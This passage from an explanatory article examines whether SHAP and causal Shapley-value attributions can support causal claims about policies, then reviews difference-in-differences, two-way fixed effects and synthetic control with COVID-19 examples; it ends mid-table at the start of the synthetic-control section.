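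The method conditions on the input of interest instead of intervening on it, so that input's own confounding remains. In the 200 cities, dense cities close their schools more often. For a dense city with closed schools, closure contributes 1.64 − 1.5 = +0.14 without density and 1.8 − 1.84 = −0.04 with density set to "dense". The average is +0.05, the same as the conditional Shapley value, although closing schools lowers R by 0.2. The score correctly measures how informative an input is once collider bias is removed, but a ministry couldn't use it to judge school closures.

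### Where the graph comes from

All these methods require a causal graph, which can rarely be determined from data alone. *Explanatory causal effects for model agnostic explanations* (2022) gives the standard example. The graphs X₁ → X₂ → X₃, X₁ ← X₂ ← X₃ and X₁ ← X₂ → X₃ all imply that X₁ and X₃ are independent given X₂, and they imply no other independence. Tests of independence therefore can't distinguish them, and such graphs are said to form an equivalence class. An analyst can sometimes narrow the class down by making additional assumptions, such as those behind the algorithm that Martin and Haufe used.

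In the two-input example, the direction of one arrow determines whether the causal share of X1 is abx₁/2 or zero. Dates and institutional knowledge settle the direction of some arrows in a graph of policies. Mobility in April can't have caused a lockdown in March. But a forecast for April may have caused it, and a graph built from dates won't include that forecast unless somebody recorded it.

In *Causal SHAP*, Ng, Wang and colleagues (2025) try to learn the graph automatically, assuming that no hidden variables influence the data. Their software draws a line between every pair of variables, removes the line if tests indicate that the two are conditionally independent, and adds arrowheads where the pattern of independence allows. It then estimates the strength of each arrow, multiplies each input's causal Shapley value by that input's share of the total strength, and rescales the results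 so that they add up to the prediction.

In one of Ng and colleagues' simulated datasets, smoking and stress raise the risk of lung cancer and also lead people to drink coffee, which is harmless. Causal SHAP gave coffee a score of 0, while a standard SHAP method gave it 1.95. For smoking and stress, Ng and colleagues report an error of 0.017 for Causal SHAP and 1.64 for the next best method. They call these figures root mean squared errors, but the figures are sums of squared errors. The actual root mean squared errors are about 0.09 and 0.90, so Causal SHAP's error is still smaller, but by a factor of ten instead of a hundred.

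The choice of benchmark also affects the comparison. For the true values, Ng and colleagues used the ordinary SHAP values of a model trained without the variables that other inputs affect. In a second dataset, sleep affects heart disease only through body mass index. Sleep's value was 3.64 in the benchmark, which leaves out body mass index, and 2.24 in Causal SHAP, which includes it. This fits the earlier finding that a cause loses credit when its mediator is also an input.

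A test of Causal SHAP on two real medical datasets added inputs to a model in order of importance and measured how quickly its predictions improved. Causal SHAP scored 0.8594 on one dataset and 0.6271 on the other, while the best rival methods scored 0.8589 and 0.6263. Scores varied by about 0.02 between runs, so these leads mean little. The test also gives higher scores for ranking predictive inputs first, whereas an analyst looking for causes needs to set predictive power aside.

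Roos, Gerwinn and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Local Explainability by Learning Causal Graphs from Data*, handle the uncertainty more openly by calculating causal Shapley values for the different graphs in the equivalence class and reporting them all. In the two-input example, the results would include both abx₁/2 and zero, so an analyst would know that the data don't settle whether X1 matters. In most of their experimental settings, the values were closer on average to the true causal Shapley values than marginal or conditional values were, even when the software had learned the wrong class. This is encouraging for explaining models, but less so for judging one policy, because the accuracy was averaged over many inputs and again measured against Shapley shares.

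A list of graphs can still omit the correct one. An equivalence class usually contains only graphs of the recorded variables, without hidden common causes. Bucur cites a study of social inequality and the spread of COVID-19 in which Banerjee and colleagues chose three plausible partial graphs by hand and compared them. Comparing graphs this way makes the assumptions visible, but it covers only the possibilities the researchers thought of.

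### What a hidden confounder does

In the earlier example of a government that acts on expected severity, the policy's true effect was −1, but a model with the policy as its only input learned +0.6. Adding a causal graph does not change the explanation in this example. For a week in which the policy is one unit stricter than average, the marginal, conditional, asymmetric and causal Shapley values are all +0.6, because all four methods describe the same model and it has only one input.

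Asymmetric and causal Shapley values use graphs of how the inputs affect each other. These graphs can keep a method from attributing one input's contribution to another. But the confounder here affects both the policy and the outcome, and the model's coefficient already includes its influence, which no graph of the inputs can remove.

Do-Shapley values cannot be computed here if the graph marks the hidden common cause. If the analyst leaves out that mark, the policy's value is +0.6 again, but it is now described as the policy's contribution to the real outcome.

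### Explaining a single event

Somebody who asks whether lockdown lowered deaths in Italy wants to know about one case, with everything that is known about it. Lee, Plecko and Bareinboim (2025), in *Causal Explanations through Counterfactual Variable Attributions*, a report from Columbia University, develop Shapley values for such questions. They compare the outcome in a case with the outcome that the same case would have had if some of its variables had taken the values they have in another case, drawn at random:

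Y(actual values) − Y(values from the random case)

They average this over many draws and divide it among the variables with the Shapley rule.

The researchers tested the method on classifiers of handwritten digits in which color was correlated with the digit. A standard classifier used the color, but one trained on grey images did not. Conditional Shapley values were identical for the two classifiers. Values based on do() differed between them but still attributed some importance to color in images of the digit 0. Those images were white, so changing the hue could have no effect. For these images, the range of possible counterfactual Shapley values always included zero, the correct value.

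In a similar test, two classifiers judged whether a person in a photograph had an open mouth, and only one relied on whether the person was smiling. Lee and colleagues explained the classifiers' judgments of 20 photographs for each combination of smiling or not smiling and open or closed mouth. The counterfactual values differed between the classifiers in the combinations where they should have (p < 0.001), but the older methods generally did not distinguish between the classifiers.

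These values can be harder to obtain than a causal effect. In the digit experiment, Lee and colleagues could only bound the values, even with data from interventions, because no experiment shows what would have happened in the same case under different conditions. The same problem arises for Italy, which also lacks data from interventions.

The random comparison also makes an attribution depend on how common a policy is. If lockdown is the only variable and nine in ten countries had one, a random draw changes Italy's value only one time in ten, so the attribution is a tenth of the lockdown's effect there. Lee and colleagues want this property because people tend to cite unusual causes when they explain an event, but a government deciding whether to repeat the policy needs to know the whole effect.

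### The claim about fiscal policy

In their review of explanation methods for economic time series, García-García and colleagues make the strongest claim for using Shapley values with a causal graph in policy analysis. In their example, a tax cut raises disposable income, which raises consumer spending. They write that standard SHAP may credit income, whereas causal Shapley values give "root cause" credit to the tax cut, and they call this distinction "vital for fiscal policy simulation".

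Suppose a $100 tax cut raises a household's disposable income by $100, the household spends $60 of it, and a correct model predicts spending from income. Standard (marginal) SHAP assigns none of the $60 to the tax cut, as its critics say. Causal Shapley values, as Heskes and colleagues define them, assign $30 to the tax cut and $30 to income. Only the asymmetric version assigns the full $60 to the tax cut. A finance ministry that used the $30 figure in a simulation would underestimate the tax cut's effect by half.

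The review also states that the interventional formula ensures that credit reflects causal influence and not spurious correlation. That is true of correlations among the inputs, but the model's estimate of how spending depends on income may still be too high if, for example, job security raises both. If the model has learned that households spend $80 of each extra $100, the asymmetric share will be $80. Households that expect the government to reverse the cut may also save more of it than households did in the past, which is an example of the Lucas critique.

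García-García and colleagues acknowledge that the method requires a causal graph, either known or discovered from data, and compare this to the identification problem in econometrics, but they don't test the fiscal claim. They also propose that a model could predict a bank's risk of default with and without a new capital rule, and they treat the difference as the causal effect. But if regulators impose stricter rules on riskier banks, that difference is confounded in the same way as in the review's example of police and crime.

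A ministry with a credible causal model of taxes, income and spending can simulate the tax cut without Shapley values. It sets the tax cut in the model, lets income respond and calculates the change in spending, which is $60. The do-Shapley calculation includes this simulation but averages its result with those of simulations in which income is held fixed and the tax cut has no effect on spending.

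## Importance rankings tested against known effects

Several teams have checked importance scores against simulations and experiments, where the true effects are known. Rankings of real policies can't be checked this way because nobody knows the true effect of a lockdown or an interest rate.

### Which customers renew

SHAP's own documentation includes one such check, co-written by Scott Lundberg, one of SHAP's inventors. In *Be careful when interpreting predictive models in search of causal insights*, Dillon, LaRiviere and colleagues simulated 10,000 subscribers and trained a boosted-tree model on eight inputs to predict who would renew. The inputs left out two variables that affect renewal: how much a customer needs the product and how many bugs the customer has run into.

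The three inputs with the highest SHAP importance were the discount offered, advertising and the number of bugs the customer reported.

| Input | True effect on renewal | Effect according to the model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Discount | Small increase | Decrease |
| Advertising | None | Increase |
| Bug reports | None | Increase |
| Sales calls | Increase | Increase, but too small |
| Economy | Increase | About right |

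The causal graph explains each row. Need affects renewal, and it also affects the discount because sales staff offer larger discounts to customers who seem uninterested. A government that tightens its measures when it expects trouble creates the same kind of confounding. In the equations, need also has a much larger effect on renewal than the discount does. For a customer with an even chance of renewing, the largest possible discount raises that chance to about 54%, while one standard deviation more need raises it to about 78%. The association the model learns between discounts and renewal therefore mostly reflects need.

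Customers' need for the product also confounds the relationship between bug reports and renewal. Customers who need the product use it more, so they run into more bugs, and they are also more likely to report them. Reporting a bug has no effect on renewal, and running into one makes renewal slightly less likely.

Advertising has no hidden confounder. The company advertises more to heavy users and soon after a product upgrade. Heavy use and recent upgrades both raise renewal, and both are inputs to the model. With unlimited data, a flexible model could learn that advertising adds nothing to them, but boosted trees tend toward simple solutions, and the advertising column summarises both causes at once. Double machine learning, which adjusts for those causes, correctly found no evidence of an effect. The time since the last upgrade has the largest effect of any recorded input in the simulation's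 equations, yet it did not rank in the top three for importance.

Sales calls lead to further interactions with the customer, which mediate part of the calls' effect. The model also had these interactions as an input, so much of the credit for the calls went to them. When Dillon and colleagues retrained the model with sales calls as its only input, the SHAP values came closer to the true effect.

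The model estimates the economy's effect correctly because nothing else in the simulation affects the economy, so it has no back-door paths, and it affects no other input. But the economy ranks below the discount, which is misleading because going from the worst economy to the best raises a 50% chance of renewal to about 67%, far more than any discount could.

The documentation also shows a chart that groups inputs by how much their information about renewal overlaps. Advertising overlaps heavily with usage and upgrades, which gives readers some warning about it. Discounts and bug reports look fairly independent of the other inputs, much as the economy does, so the chart gives no warning that they have a confounder missing from the data.

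### Five hundred systems at a time

One simulation can show that an error is possible but not how common it is. Flaxman and colleagues ran a much larger test for FADO, their method for estimating causal effects directly from a table of data. In each of eight settings, they generated 500 random causal systems and simulated 512 rows from each. For every input X they calculated the true effect

τ = (E[Y | do(X = +1)] − E[Y | do(X = −1)]) / σ

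X is measured in standard deviations from its mean, and σ is the standard deviation of the outcome. They then calculated the correlation between each method's scores and the true effects, where 1 is a perfect match.

| Method | Lowest of the eight settings | Highest |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Linear regression with all inputs | 0.13 | 0.59 |
| Permutation importance | 0.25 | 0.62 |
| SHAP | 0.34 | 0.64 |
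| Correlation of each input with the outcome | 0.52 | 0.64 |
| FADO | 0.79 | 0.98 |

Plain correlation, which requires no model, beat SHAP in seven of eight settings and tied in the other. SHAP also got worse as the number of inputs grew. In linear systems with non-normal noise, its score fell from 0.51 with five inputs to 0.34 with thirteen.

The very small simulated systems from earlier suggest why. The table gives averages over 50 versions of each system. Flaxman and colleagues doubled the correlations because twice the correlation equals τ when a cause is linear and unconfounded. They also gave each SHAP score the sign of the correlation.

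| Input | True effect | Correlation, doubled | SHAP | FADO |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Direct cause of the outcome | 1.33 | 1.34 | 0.52 | 0.66 |
| Cause that works through another input | 1.08 | 1.08 | 0.08 | 0.56 |
| No effect, but shares a recorded cause with the outcome | 0 | 1.15 | 0.07 | 0.01 |
| Consequence of the outcome | 0 | 1.36 | 0.52 | 0.00 |

Unlike correlation, SHAP handles a recorded confounder well. But when a cause acts through other inputs, SHAP scores it barely higher than an input with no effect, while correlation captures the effect.

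The overall scores depend on how often each pattern occurs in the simulated systems. These systems seem to include many inputs that come after the outcome, which an analyst forecasting next month's infections from this month's data would not have. SHAP may therefore score lower on the benchmark than it would on a forecasting problem. However, policies often work through other variables, such as mobility, and SHAP misses these indirect effects.

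Other simulations gave similar results. *Causal Integrated Gradients* (2026) ranked inputs that no other input affects, and found that conditional SHAP matched the true order much less closely than causal Shapley values did. But causal Shapley values did less well in the FADO tests, which covered all inputs. Even with the true causal model supplied, their correlation with the effects was only 0.52 to 0.77, compared with 0.94 to 0.98 for do-Shapley values.

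### What FADO learns from simulations

FADO is a transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models. Flaxman and colleagues trained it on about 1.2 million simulated tables. For each table, a program drew a causal system at random from eleven families, which include linear systems, curved relationships, small neural networks and systems with hidden confounders. The program then simulated observations from that system to fill the table and calculated the effect of intervening on each input. FADO was trained to predict these effects from the table alone.

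A user can then give FADO a new table without a causal graph, and it estimates the effect of every input at once. Observational data cannot identify effects without assumptions, and FADO's assumptions are in the systems it was trained on, which act as a Bayesian prior.

Suppose X and Y are normally distributed with a correlation of 0.6. The effect of X on Y is 1.2 if X causes Y and 0 if Y causes X, but both systems produce exactly the same data. If the training systems contained the two equally often, the best-trained network would estimate 0.6, the average of the two effects, which is wrong in both cases. If X caused Y in nine out of ten training systems, the network would estimate 1.08 from the same data.

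FADO scored 0.98 in linear systems with five inputs and noise that was not normally distributed, because such noise makes the direction of cause detectable from the data. It scored 0.79 with normal noise and 0.83 with hidden confounders. The test systems came from the same families as the training systems, so these scores measure FADO's performance when its prior is right. In both training families with hidden confounders, the hidden variable affects three recorded variables. In the earlier policy example, expected severity affects only two, the policy and the outcome, so the example does not match either family exactly.

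FADO's 95% uncertainty intervals are also too narrow. Across five kinds of system, they contained the true effect between 39% and 82% of the time. They are still somewhat useful, because the estimates with the widest intervals tended to be the least accurate.

### An email experiment

A retailer randomly chose which customers would receive an email about men's merchandise and recorded who then visited its website. Because the assignment was random, the email's effect is known to be +0.22 on FADO's scale. Flaxman and colleagues added a column that leaked the outcome (a noisy copy of it), a column correlated with the email, and three columns of pure noise. They gave FADO the data without marking which column was the treatment.

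| Column | True effect | Mean SHAP importance | FADO's estimate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Leaked outcome | 0 | 3.67 | +1.03 |
| Email | +0.22 | 0.09 | −0.01 |
| Column correlated with the email | 0 | 0.07 | +0.16 |
| Pure noise (three columns) | 0 | 0.07 to 0.09 | −0.02 |

SHAP ranked the leak first, which correctly describes a model that relied on it almost completely. The email's score matched that of a noise column to two decimal places. FADO did no better. It gave the leak a large effect, missed the email's effect, and attributed some of that effect to a column that only accompanied the email. A standard causal estimator, applied to each column in turn, also gave the leak a large effect (+1.08) and the email a small one (+0.03).

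Flaxman and colleagues say FADO missed the email's effect because it tends to underestimate effects. The leak probably made this worse, since a near-copy of the outcome leaves little for the email to explain. An analyst can avoid such leaks by removing any column recorded after the outcome, but that requires knowing what each column means, and FADO receives only the numbers.

FADO did better without added columns. In data from 124 real randomised trials, its estimates for the treatment had a correlation of 0.85 with the trials' results. But those results were differences in average outcome between the treated and untreated groups, which anyone can calculate from the same table. The test shows that FADO usually finds an unconfounded effect, but not whether it can remove confounding.

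Flaxman and colleagues did not design FADO for time series. It treats the rows of a table as an unordered set, so shuffling the weeks of an epidemic would not change its output. None of the eleven training families includes a policy that responds to last week's outcome. An analyst could add lagged values as extra columns, but the network was not trained on how such rows depend on each other.

### Twelve rules for a disease

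A policy's place in a sequence can matter as much as whether it was adopted, and the same is true of events in childhood. Coupland, Scheidwasser and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the potential and limitations of deep learning and explainable AI*, simulated 100,000 people from birth to their sixteenth birthday, with yearly counts of three kinds of adversity (loss, socioeconomic hardship and family dynamics). They wrote twelve rules for who would develop a disease and trained six models, from logistic regression to neural networks, to learn each rule from the data.

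The SHAP plots were informative for a simple rule in which the risk was a weighted sum of losses, with early losses counting more. They correctly showed that only losses mattered and that their influence declined with age.

Under another rule, people developed the disease if a family event came before their first loss. The plots for the whole population identified both kinds of event but did not show that their order mattered. Plots for individual people did show this. For one person who had suffered only a loss, the absence of an earlier family event counted against a prediction of disease, as the rule implies.

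In a more complicated version, socioeconomic hardship could cancel the effect of this sequence. The four neural networks predicted the disease almost perfectly, with scores of 98.9% to 99.98% on a measure suited to rare outcomes. For one sick person, the most accurate network's SHAP values showed every family event as lowering the predicted risk of disease, although a family event was part of the cause. For a person whom hardship had protected, many of the models gave the hardship almost no influence. None of the six models' explanations showed the true role of family events.

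Hidden confounding can't explain this mismatch, because every cause was an input. Coupland and colleagues see it as evidence that such explanations work poorly on data with many inputs and a structure in time. A list of separate contributions from each event and year is also poorly suited to expressing a rule about order. The evidence is less systematic than FADO's, because it comes from reading plots, some of them for just one sick and one healthy person. But it shows that an explanation can have the wrong sign even when the model predicts almost perfectly and no confounder is missing.

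### Does a ranking at least suggest good hypotheses?

Many researchers who use SHAP would accept these results and say that they use the ranking to choose what to study next, not as proof. *Construction of an interpretable prediction model for poor functional outcome*, a paper on predicting recovery after a type of brain haemorrhage, describes its SHAP results as "hypothesis-generating rather than confirmatory". *Rule of Thumb* (2026) examined 1,151 articles on explainable AI and science and found that 4.9% used explanations to propose new hypotheses. Of those, 70% used SHAP.

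*In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (2024) argues that explanations have produced new hypotheses in biomedical research when scientists used them as part of a wider process of inquiry. *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation* (2024) criticizes causal readings of explanations but still recommends using them to propose hypotheses, though not to validate them. It cites a study of restaurants by Zhang and Luo, who used SHAP to find inputs that might affect survival and then estimated their effects with a causal inference method. *The role of causality in explainable artificial intelligence* (2023) reviews a similar argument by Zednik and Boelsen that explanations can suggest experiments worth doing, even though they are imperfect guides to causes.

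The defence of importance rankings as a source of hypotheses is reasonable, but researchers can test it. A good source should find real causes, preferably ones that an easier method would miss, without suggesting so many false ones that the real ones are hard to pick out.

Some of the best evidence for using feature importance to find causal effects comes from genetics. In *CausalBench*, Chevalley, Roohani and colleagues (2022) used experiments in which biologists had suppressed hundreds of genes one at a time and measured the activity of the others. They used a dozen methods to list which genes affect which. One method, GRNBoost, trains a model to predict each gene from all the others and ranks the pairs by feature importance (*The CausalBench challenge*, 2023). GRNBoost found more of the real effects than any other method, but its list also included many false ones. On a combined score,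 it came first in one type of cell and second in the other, ahead of most methods built to find causes.

An importance ranking can therefore be a useful first filter for a laboratory that can test hundreds of candidates, but it was not clearly better than simpler filters. The method that beat GRNBoost in the second type of cell relies mainly on how much each gene's activity varies. One entry in the later competition sensibly ranked pairs mainly by the results of actual interventions and used importance scores only where those results were unclear.

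SHAP can also find patterns that a simple filter would miss. Orsini, Moore and Wolk (2022), in *Interaction Analysis Based on Shapley Values and Extreme Gradient Boosting*, simulated 1,000 studies of 47,770 people in which a healthy diet lowered mortality more for women than for men. SHAP showed the right direction of this difference in 86% of the studies when the difference was small, 99% when it was moderate and 100% when it was large. A logistic regression did slightly better, at 93%, 100% and 100%, but Orsini and colleagues had specified the difference in that model in advance. These results are encouraging for a ministry that wants to know whether a policy works better in some places than in others. But the data included every relevant predictor, and because every simulation contained a real difference, the results do not show how often SHAP would indicate one that doesn't exist.

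Importance rankings are less useful for choosing which policies to study. In the renewal example, the company would spend its first three experiments on advertising and bug reports, which have no effect, and on discounts, which it would expect to do harm. It would probably discover its mistakes eventually, at some cost. Missing the real causes that rank low is a bigger problem, because nobody follows them up. A policy that works through a mediator is likely to rank low, although plain correlation would have found it in FADO's small systems.

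A false hypothesis does little harm only if the next test can reject it. Geneticists can test a hypothesis about a gene by suppressing the gene. An analyst of past policies often has only the data that produced the ranking, and those data still lack the same confounders. The next test therefore needs new information, such as a record of why governments acted, or places where the timing of a policy had nothing to do with the outcome.

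### A caveat and then a causal claim

Researchers can propose a hypothesis and accept it within the same paragraph. Ravkin, Yom-Tov and Nesher (2022), in *The Effect of Nonpharmaceutical Interventions Implemented in Response to the COVID-19 Pandemic*, studied respiratory syncytial virus (RSV), a common cause of serious illness in young children. Its usual winter wave came late in 2020–21 and differed in size, and they wanted to know which pandemic measures were responsible.

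Researchers used Google searches for RSV in 31 countries as a substitute for case counts. In the eight countries where they could compare the two, the average correlation was 0.61. They fitted one linear regression to the delay of each country's peak and another to its height, and used SHAP to rank the measures. They concluded that measures reducing travel were particularly relevant and that closing kindergartens and daycare centers lowered the peak.

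In its limitations section, the paper warns that the associations "cannot be used to infer causal insights without further study". In the next two sentences, it says that the measures did influence RSV and that their introduction should count as "a natural experiment from which a causal effect can be inferred".

This argument has some merit, because governments were responding to COVID-19 and not to RSV, which removes the most direct form of confounding. But a natural experiment also requires countries with different measures to be otherwise comparable. Ravkin and colleagues note that countries with more COVID-19 probably introduced more measures at once. Families in those countries may also have chosen to keep their children at home. The regressions did not include climate, which Ravkin and colleagues call a universally recognised factor in RSV.

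The dataset was also far too small for a ranking, with only 31 countries for the 19 predictors in each regression. On average, 19 columns of random numbers would explain about 63% of the variation in a dataset of that size, and Ravkin and colleagues had already selected the predictors that fitted best. Their adjusted figures of about 80% correct for the number of predictors but not for this selection. They used conditional SHAP values to handle measures that coincided, but these values can credit a measure for others that accompanied it.

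Limits on gatherings of 250 to 500 people were associated with a higher RSV peak and a shorter delay. Interpreted the same way as the result for travel restrictions, this would mean that the limits made RSV worse. Ravkin and colleagues instead took it as a sign that limits at this level are less effective. That reading is more plausible, but it comes from prior knowledge about how viruses spread, not from the ranking.

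## Comparing places and periods with and without the policy

Ravkin and colleagues called the pandemic measures a natural experiment, but their regressions did not estimate the course RSV would have taken without the measures. Researchers who evaluate policies usually start from one policy instead of a list of inputs, and use other places or earlier periods to estimate the outcome without that policy, called the counterfactual. Each of the main designs relies on a narrower assumption about the comparison instead of requiring a record of every confounder.

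### Difference-in-differences

Suppose a region introduces a policy, and weekly infections per 100,000 people fall from 100 to 90. Over the same weeks, they fall from 100 to 97 in a comparison region without the policy.

| | Before | After | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Region with the policy | 100 | 90 | −10 |
| Comparison region | 100 | 97 | −3 |

The comparison region suggests that infections would have fallen by 3 anyway. The estimated effect is the rest of the fall, −10 − (−3) = −7. For many places, the formula is

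E[Y_after − Y_before | P = 1] − E[Y_after − Y_before | P = 0]

This comparison estimates the policy's average effect in the places that adopted it. *What makes a study design quasi-experimental?* (2025) lists three assumptions behind the estimate, none of which can be verified from the data. The first is that the policy is well defined. The second is that outcomes before the policy did not depend on whether it was coming. The third, called parallel trends, is that without the policy, the average outcome would have changed by the same amount in the places that adopted it and the places that did not.

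The two regions can start from different levels. If infections in the comparison region had gone from 60 to 57, the estimate would still be −7. So anything that raises infections by a constant amount in one region, such as density, cancels out even if nobody has recorded it, but a confounder that changes over time, such as the severity a government expects next month, does not.

The scale also matters when the regions start at different levels. A fall from 60 to 57 is 5%. If the region with the policy would have had the same percentage change without it, its infections would have gone from 100 to 95, and the effect is −5 instead of −7. Trends that are parallel in levels are generally not parallel in logarithms, so at most one of these answers is right.

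*Using Difference-in-Differences to Identify Causal Effects of COVID-19 Policies* (Goodman-Bacon and Marcus, 2020) describes the problems with comparing Madrid and Liverpool. Spain locked down on 14 March 2020 and the UK on 24 March, so for ten days only Madrid was under lockdown. But Spain also closed schools on 13 March and banned public events on the 14th, so the comparison would estimate the combined effect of all three measures. Madrid's outbreak was growing much faster in early March, which may be why Spain acted first, and it might have peaked sooner even without a lockdown. People in both cities had started avoiding public transport days before their lockdowns. The two cities were also connected, since 3,000 football fans travelled from Spain to Liverpool for a match on 11 March.

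Ten days is also too short. Half of infected people take more than about five days to develop symptoms, and reporting adds further delay, so a lockdown could hardly have affected the cases recorded on many of those days.

The standard check is an event study, which estimates the difference between the two groups separately for each day before and after the policy. If governments act because an outbreak is getting worse, the estimates should rise in the days before the policy. If reported cases drop on the day a lockdown begins, something else must have caused the drop. Flat estimates before the policy support the assumption but don't prove it, because the assumption is about what would have happened afterwards without the policy.

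### Why epidemics strain parallel trends

Suppose infections grow by 20% a week in two regions, from 100 to 120 in one and from 50 to 60 in the other. If the first region had introduced a useless policy that week, difference-in-differences would estimate that the policy added 10 infections. Taking logarithms removes this error when the growth rates are equal, because both logarithms rise by 0.18. If infections grow by 20% in one region and 10% in the other, the logarithms rise by different amounts, and a useless policy would again appear to have an effect.

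Feng and Bilinski (2024), in *Parallel Trends in an Unparalleled Pandemic*, worked out what parallel trends require for different outcomes in a standard epidemic model. Their conditions involve the contact rate, which is the number of people each infected person would infect per period if everyone else were susceptible:

contact rate = new infections / (people infected × share of people still susceptible)

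| Outcome | Initial infections in the two groups | Contact rates without the policy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| New infections | Must be equal | Must be equal |
| Logarithm of new infections | Can differ | Must be equal |
| Logarithm of the growth in infections | Can differ | Can differ by a constant ratio, under further conditions |
| Logarithm of R | Can differ | Can differ by a constant ratio |
| Logarithm of the contact rate | Can differ | Can differ by a constant ratio |

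Every row except the last also requires that the share of people still susceptible hardly changes. In the last row, that share can change as long as the researcher knows it.

Feng and Bilinski reviewed 29 difference-in-differences studies of COVID-19 in leading journals. Seventeen used the number or rate of cases or deaths as the outcome, which has the strictest conditions, and over 85% of the 29 gave no specific epidemiological reason for their choice of outcome. Less demanding outcomes such as R and the contact rate also depend on assumptions, because researchers have to estimate them with a model of the disease.

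An event study may not reveal the problem, because early in a wave infections are low everywhere and the curves look alike. They separate later even if no government acts. *On the Use of Two-Way Fixed Effects Models for Policy Evaluation* (2021) shows that standard regressions can then estimate a statistically significant effect for a policy that does not change the infection rate.

Changing the outcome does not solve every problem. *Researchers' Degrees-of-Flexibility and the Credibility of Difference-in-Differences Estimates* re-examined studies of whether pandemic policies kept people apart. Adding control variables one after another, the usual robustness check, hardly changed the estimates, but small changes to the outcome variable or its scale changed them a lot and sometimes gave contradictory results.

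### Places that adopt the policy at different dates

With many places and dates, researchers usually run a single regression, called a two-way fixed effects regression, that includes the policy variable and an indicator for each place and each period. Its estimate of the policy's effect can be wrong even when trends are perfectly parallel.

In the following example, the outcome would be 100 in both regions without the policy. The policy lowers the outcome by 2 in the first period it is in force and by 8 in the second. One region adopts it in period 2 and the other in period 3.

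| Period | Early region | Late region |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 100 | 100 |
| 2 | 98 | 100 |
| 3 | 92 | 98 |

The three true effects are −2, −8 and −2, but the regression estimate is +1. The reason, which Andrew Goodman-Bacon showed and *Simple Diagnostics for Two-Way Fixed Effects* (2021) summarizes, is that the regression averages every two-group comparison in the data. This example has two comparisons. Between periods 1 and 2, the early region changes by −2 and the late region by 0, a difference of −2. Between periods 2 and 3, the late region adopts the policy and changes by −2, while the early region, now the comparison group, changes by −6, a difference of +4. The average of −2 and +4 is +1.

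The second comparison is faulty because the early region already has the policy, and the policy's growing effect there makes the late region look as if it did badly. If the effect had stayed at −2, the regression would have given the right answer. A linear forecasting model with the same indicators as inputs would also learn a coefficient of +1.

*Two-way fixed effects estimators with heterogeneous treatment effects* (2018) shows that a regression using changes from one period to the next can still give long-run effects a negative weight, though not the effect in the period when a place adopts the policy.

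Newer estimators avoid the faulty comparisons by comparing adopters only with places that have not yet adopted the policy. In the example, they would use periods 1 and 2 and correctly estimate the first effect as −2. They could not estimate the effect of −8, because by period 3 every region has the policy.

Adding more policies to the regression creates another problem, called contamination in *Two-way Fixed Effects and Differences-in-Differences Estimators with Several Treatments* (de Chaisemartin and D'Haultfœuille, 2020). Suppose one region introduces masks and school closures together while another only closes schools. Subtracting the second region's change in R from the first's isolates the effect of masks if closing schools lowers R equally in both. But if closing schools lowers R by 0.3 in the first region and by 0.1 in the second, the estimate for masks includes an extra −0.2 that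 comes from the school closures.

They prove that each policy's coefficient is a weighted sum of its own effects plus a weighted sum of the other policies' effects. The weights in the second sum add up to zero, so that sum is zero if each of the other policies has the same effect everywhere. Otherwise, controlling for another policy can bias the estimate more than leaving it out. In a study of two daycare regulations, the largest possible bias was almost five times as large when the regression included both regulations as when it included only the one of interest.

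An alternative to the regression compares places that changed only one policy with places that started with the same policies and changed none. Few places qualify, so the estimate may be imprecise and may not apply elsewhere. In the daycare study, this estimate was much closer to zero than the regression's.

### Eight measures in 175 countries

*Estimating worldwide effects of non-pharmaceutical interventions on COVID-19 incidence and population mobility* (Askitas, Tatsiramos and Verheyden, 2021) extended the event study to policies that overlap. It scored eight measures from 1 (a local recommendation) to 6 (a strict nationwide rule) and followed daily cases for up to 45 days before and after each measure was introduced.

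They ran a regression for each measure, with the logarithm of daily cases as the outcome. Each regression had a separate coefficient for each day before or after the measure began, except the early days used as the reference period. The regressions adjusted for permanent differences between countries, the time since the first case, the day of the week, the weather and the number of people recently infected. To account for the other measures, they included those measures' average score on the same day, again with a coefficient for each day. The main sample contained only countries that had acted before their 300th case, so that they were at a similar stage of the epidemic.

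| Measure | Estimated effect on daily cases |
| --- | --- |
| Closing workplaces | About −15% per level after six weeks |
| Closing schools | About −12% per level after six weeks |
| Canceling public events | About −12% per level after six weeks |
| Restricting private gatherings | About −12% per level after six weeks |
| Stay-at-home rules | A reduction for a limited number of days, after a delay |
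| International travel controls | A reduction for about two and a half weeks |
| Closing public transport | Negligible |
| Restricting internal movement | Negligible |

If each level reduced cases by the same 12%, a strict nationwide school closure would cut them by about 54%. When Askitas and colleagues left out the adjustment for other measures, all eight measures looked almost equally effective, as one would expect if each measure's estimate included the effects of the others.

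The adjustment is rough, because a single average gives a point of travel control the same weight as a point of workplace closure. If the average covers only the measures in force, it is also the same whether one other measure is at level 4 or seven are. Askitas and colleagues also tried splitting the other measures into two groups and controlling for the full set in force, and report that the results were qualitatively unchanged. That makes the rough average less worrying, but contamination can remain if a measure's effect varies between countries.

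Controlling for the number of people recently infected is more problematic because, like last week's infections in a forecasting model, that number picks up part of a measure's effect. The total reduction in daily cases may therefore be well above the 12%.

Countries generally closed public transport after other measures had already emptied the buses and trains. Askitas and colleagues estimate what the closure added, and they do not conclude that it is useless. They also assume that, given the controls, the timing and strictness of measures were as good as random among countries that acted early. When they included countries that had acted later, the estimates were similar, but trends before the measures were no longer parallel.

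Researchers still disagree about whether the effects of such measures can be separated. In *A comparative analysis of the effects of containment policies*, Podrecca, Parimbelli and colleagues (2023) describe an exchange about the 11-country study that credited lockdown with an 81% reduction in R. Soltesz and colleagues found that subtle changes in how measures were defined greatly changed their estimated effects, and argued that the data could not reliably quantify the effect of any single measure. Flaxman replied that data from enough countries could do so in principle, and used an extended model in which effects varied between countries. Podrecca and colleagues merged related measures into indices such as "social distancing" and "business restrictions". They warn that analysing two near-identical mask rules as separate policies could lead to the wrong conclusion that neither works.

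### Synthetic control

Often no single place resembles the one that adopted the policy, but a mixture of several may. A synthetic control is a weighted average of places without the policy, with weights that reproduce the past of the place that has it. The weights cannot be negative and must add up to 1. In the simplest version, the analyst chooses them to minimize

Σ_t (Y_t − Σ_j w_j Y_jt)²

over the periods before the policy, where Y_t is the outcome in the place with the policy, Y_jt is the outcome in comparison place j, and w_j is that place's weight. In this example, the policy begins in week 4.

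| Week | Region with the policy | B | C | D | Half B, half C |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
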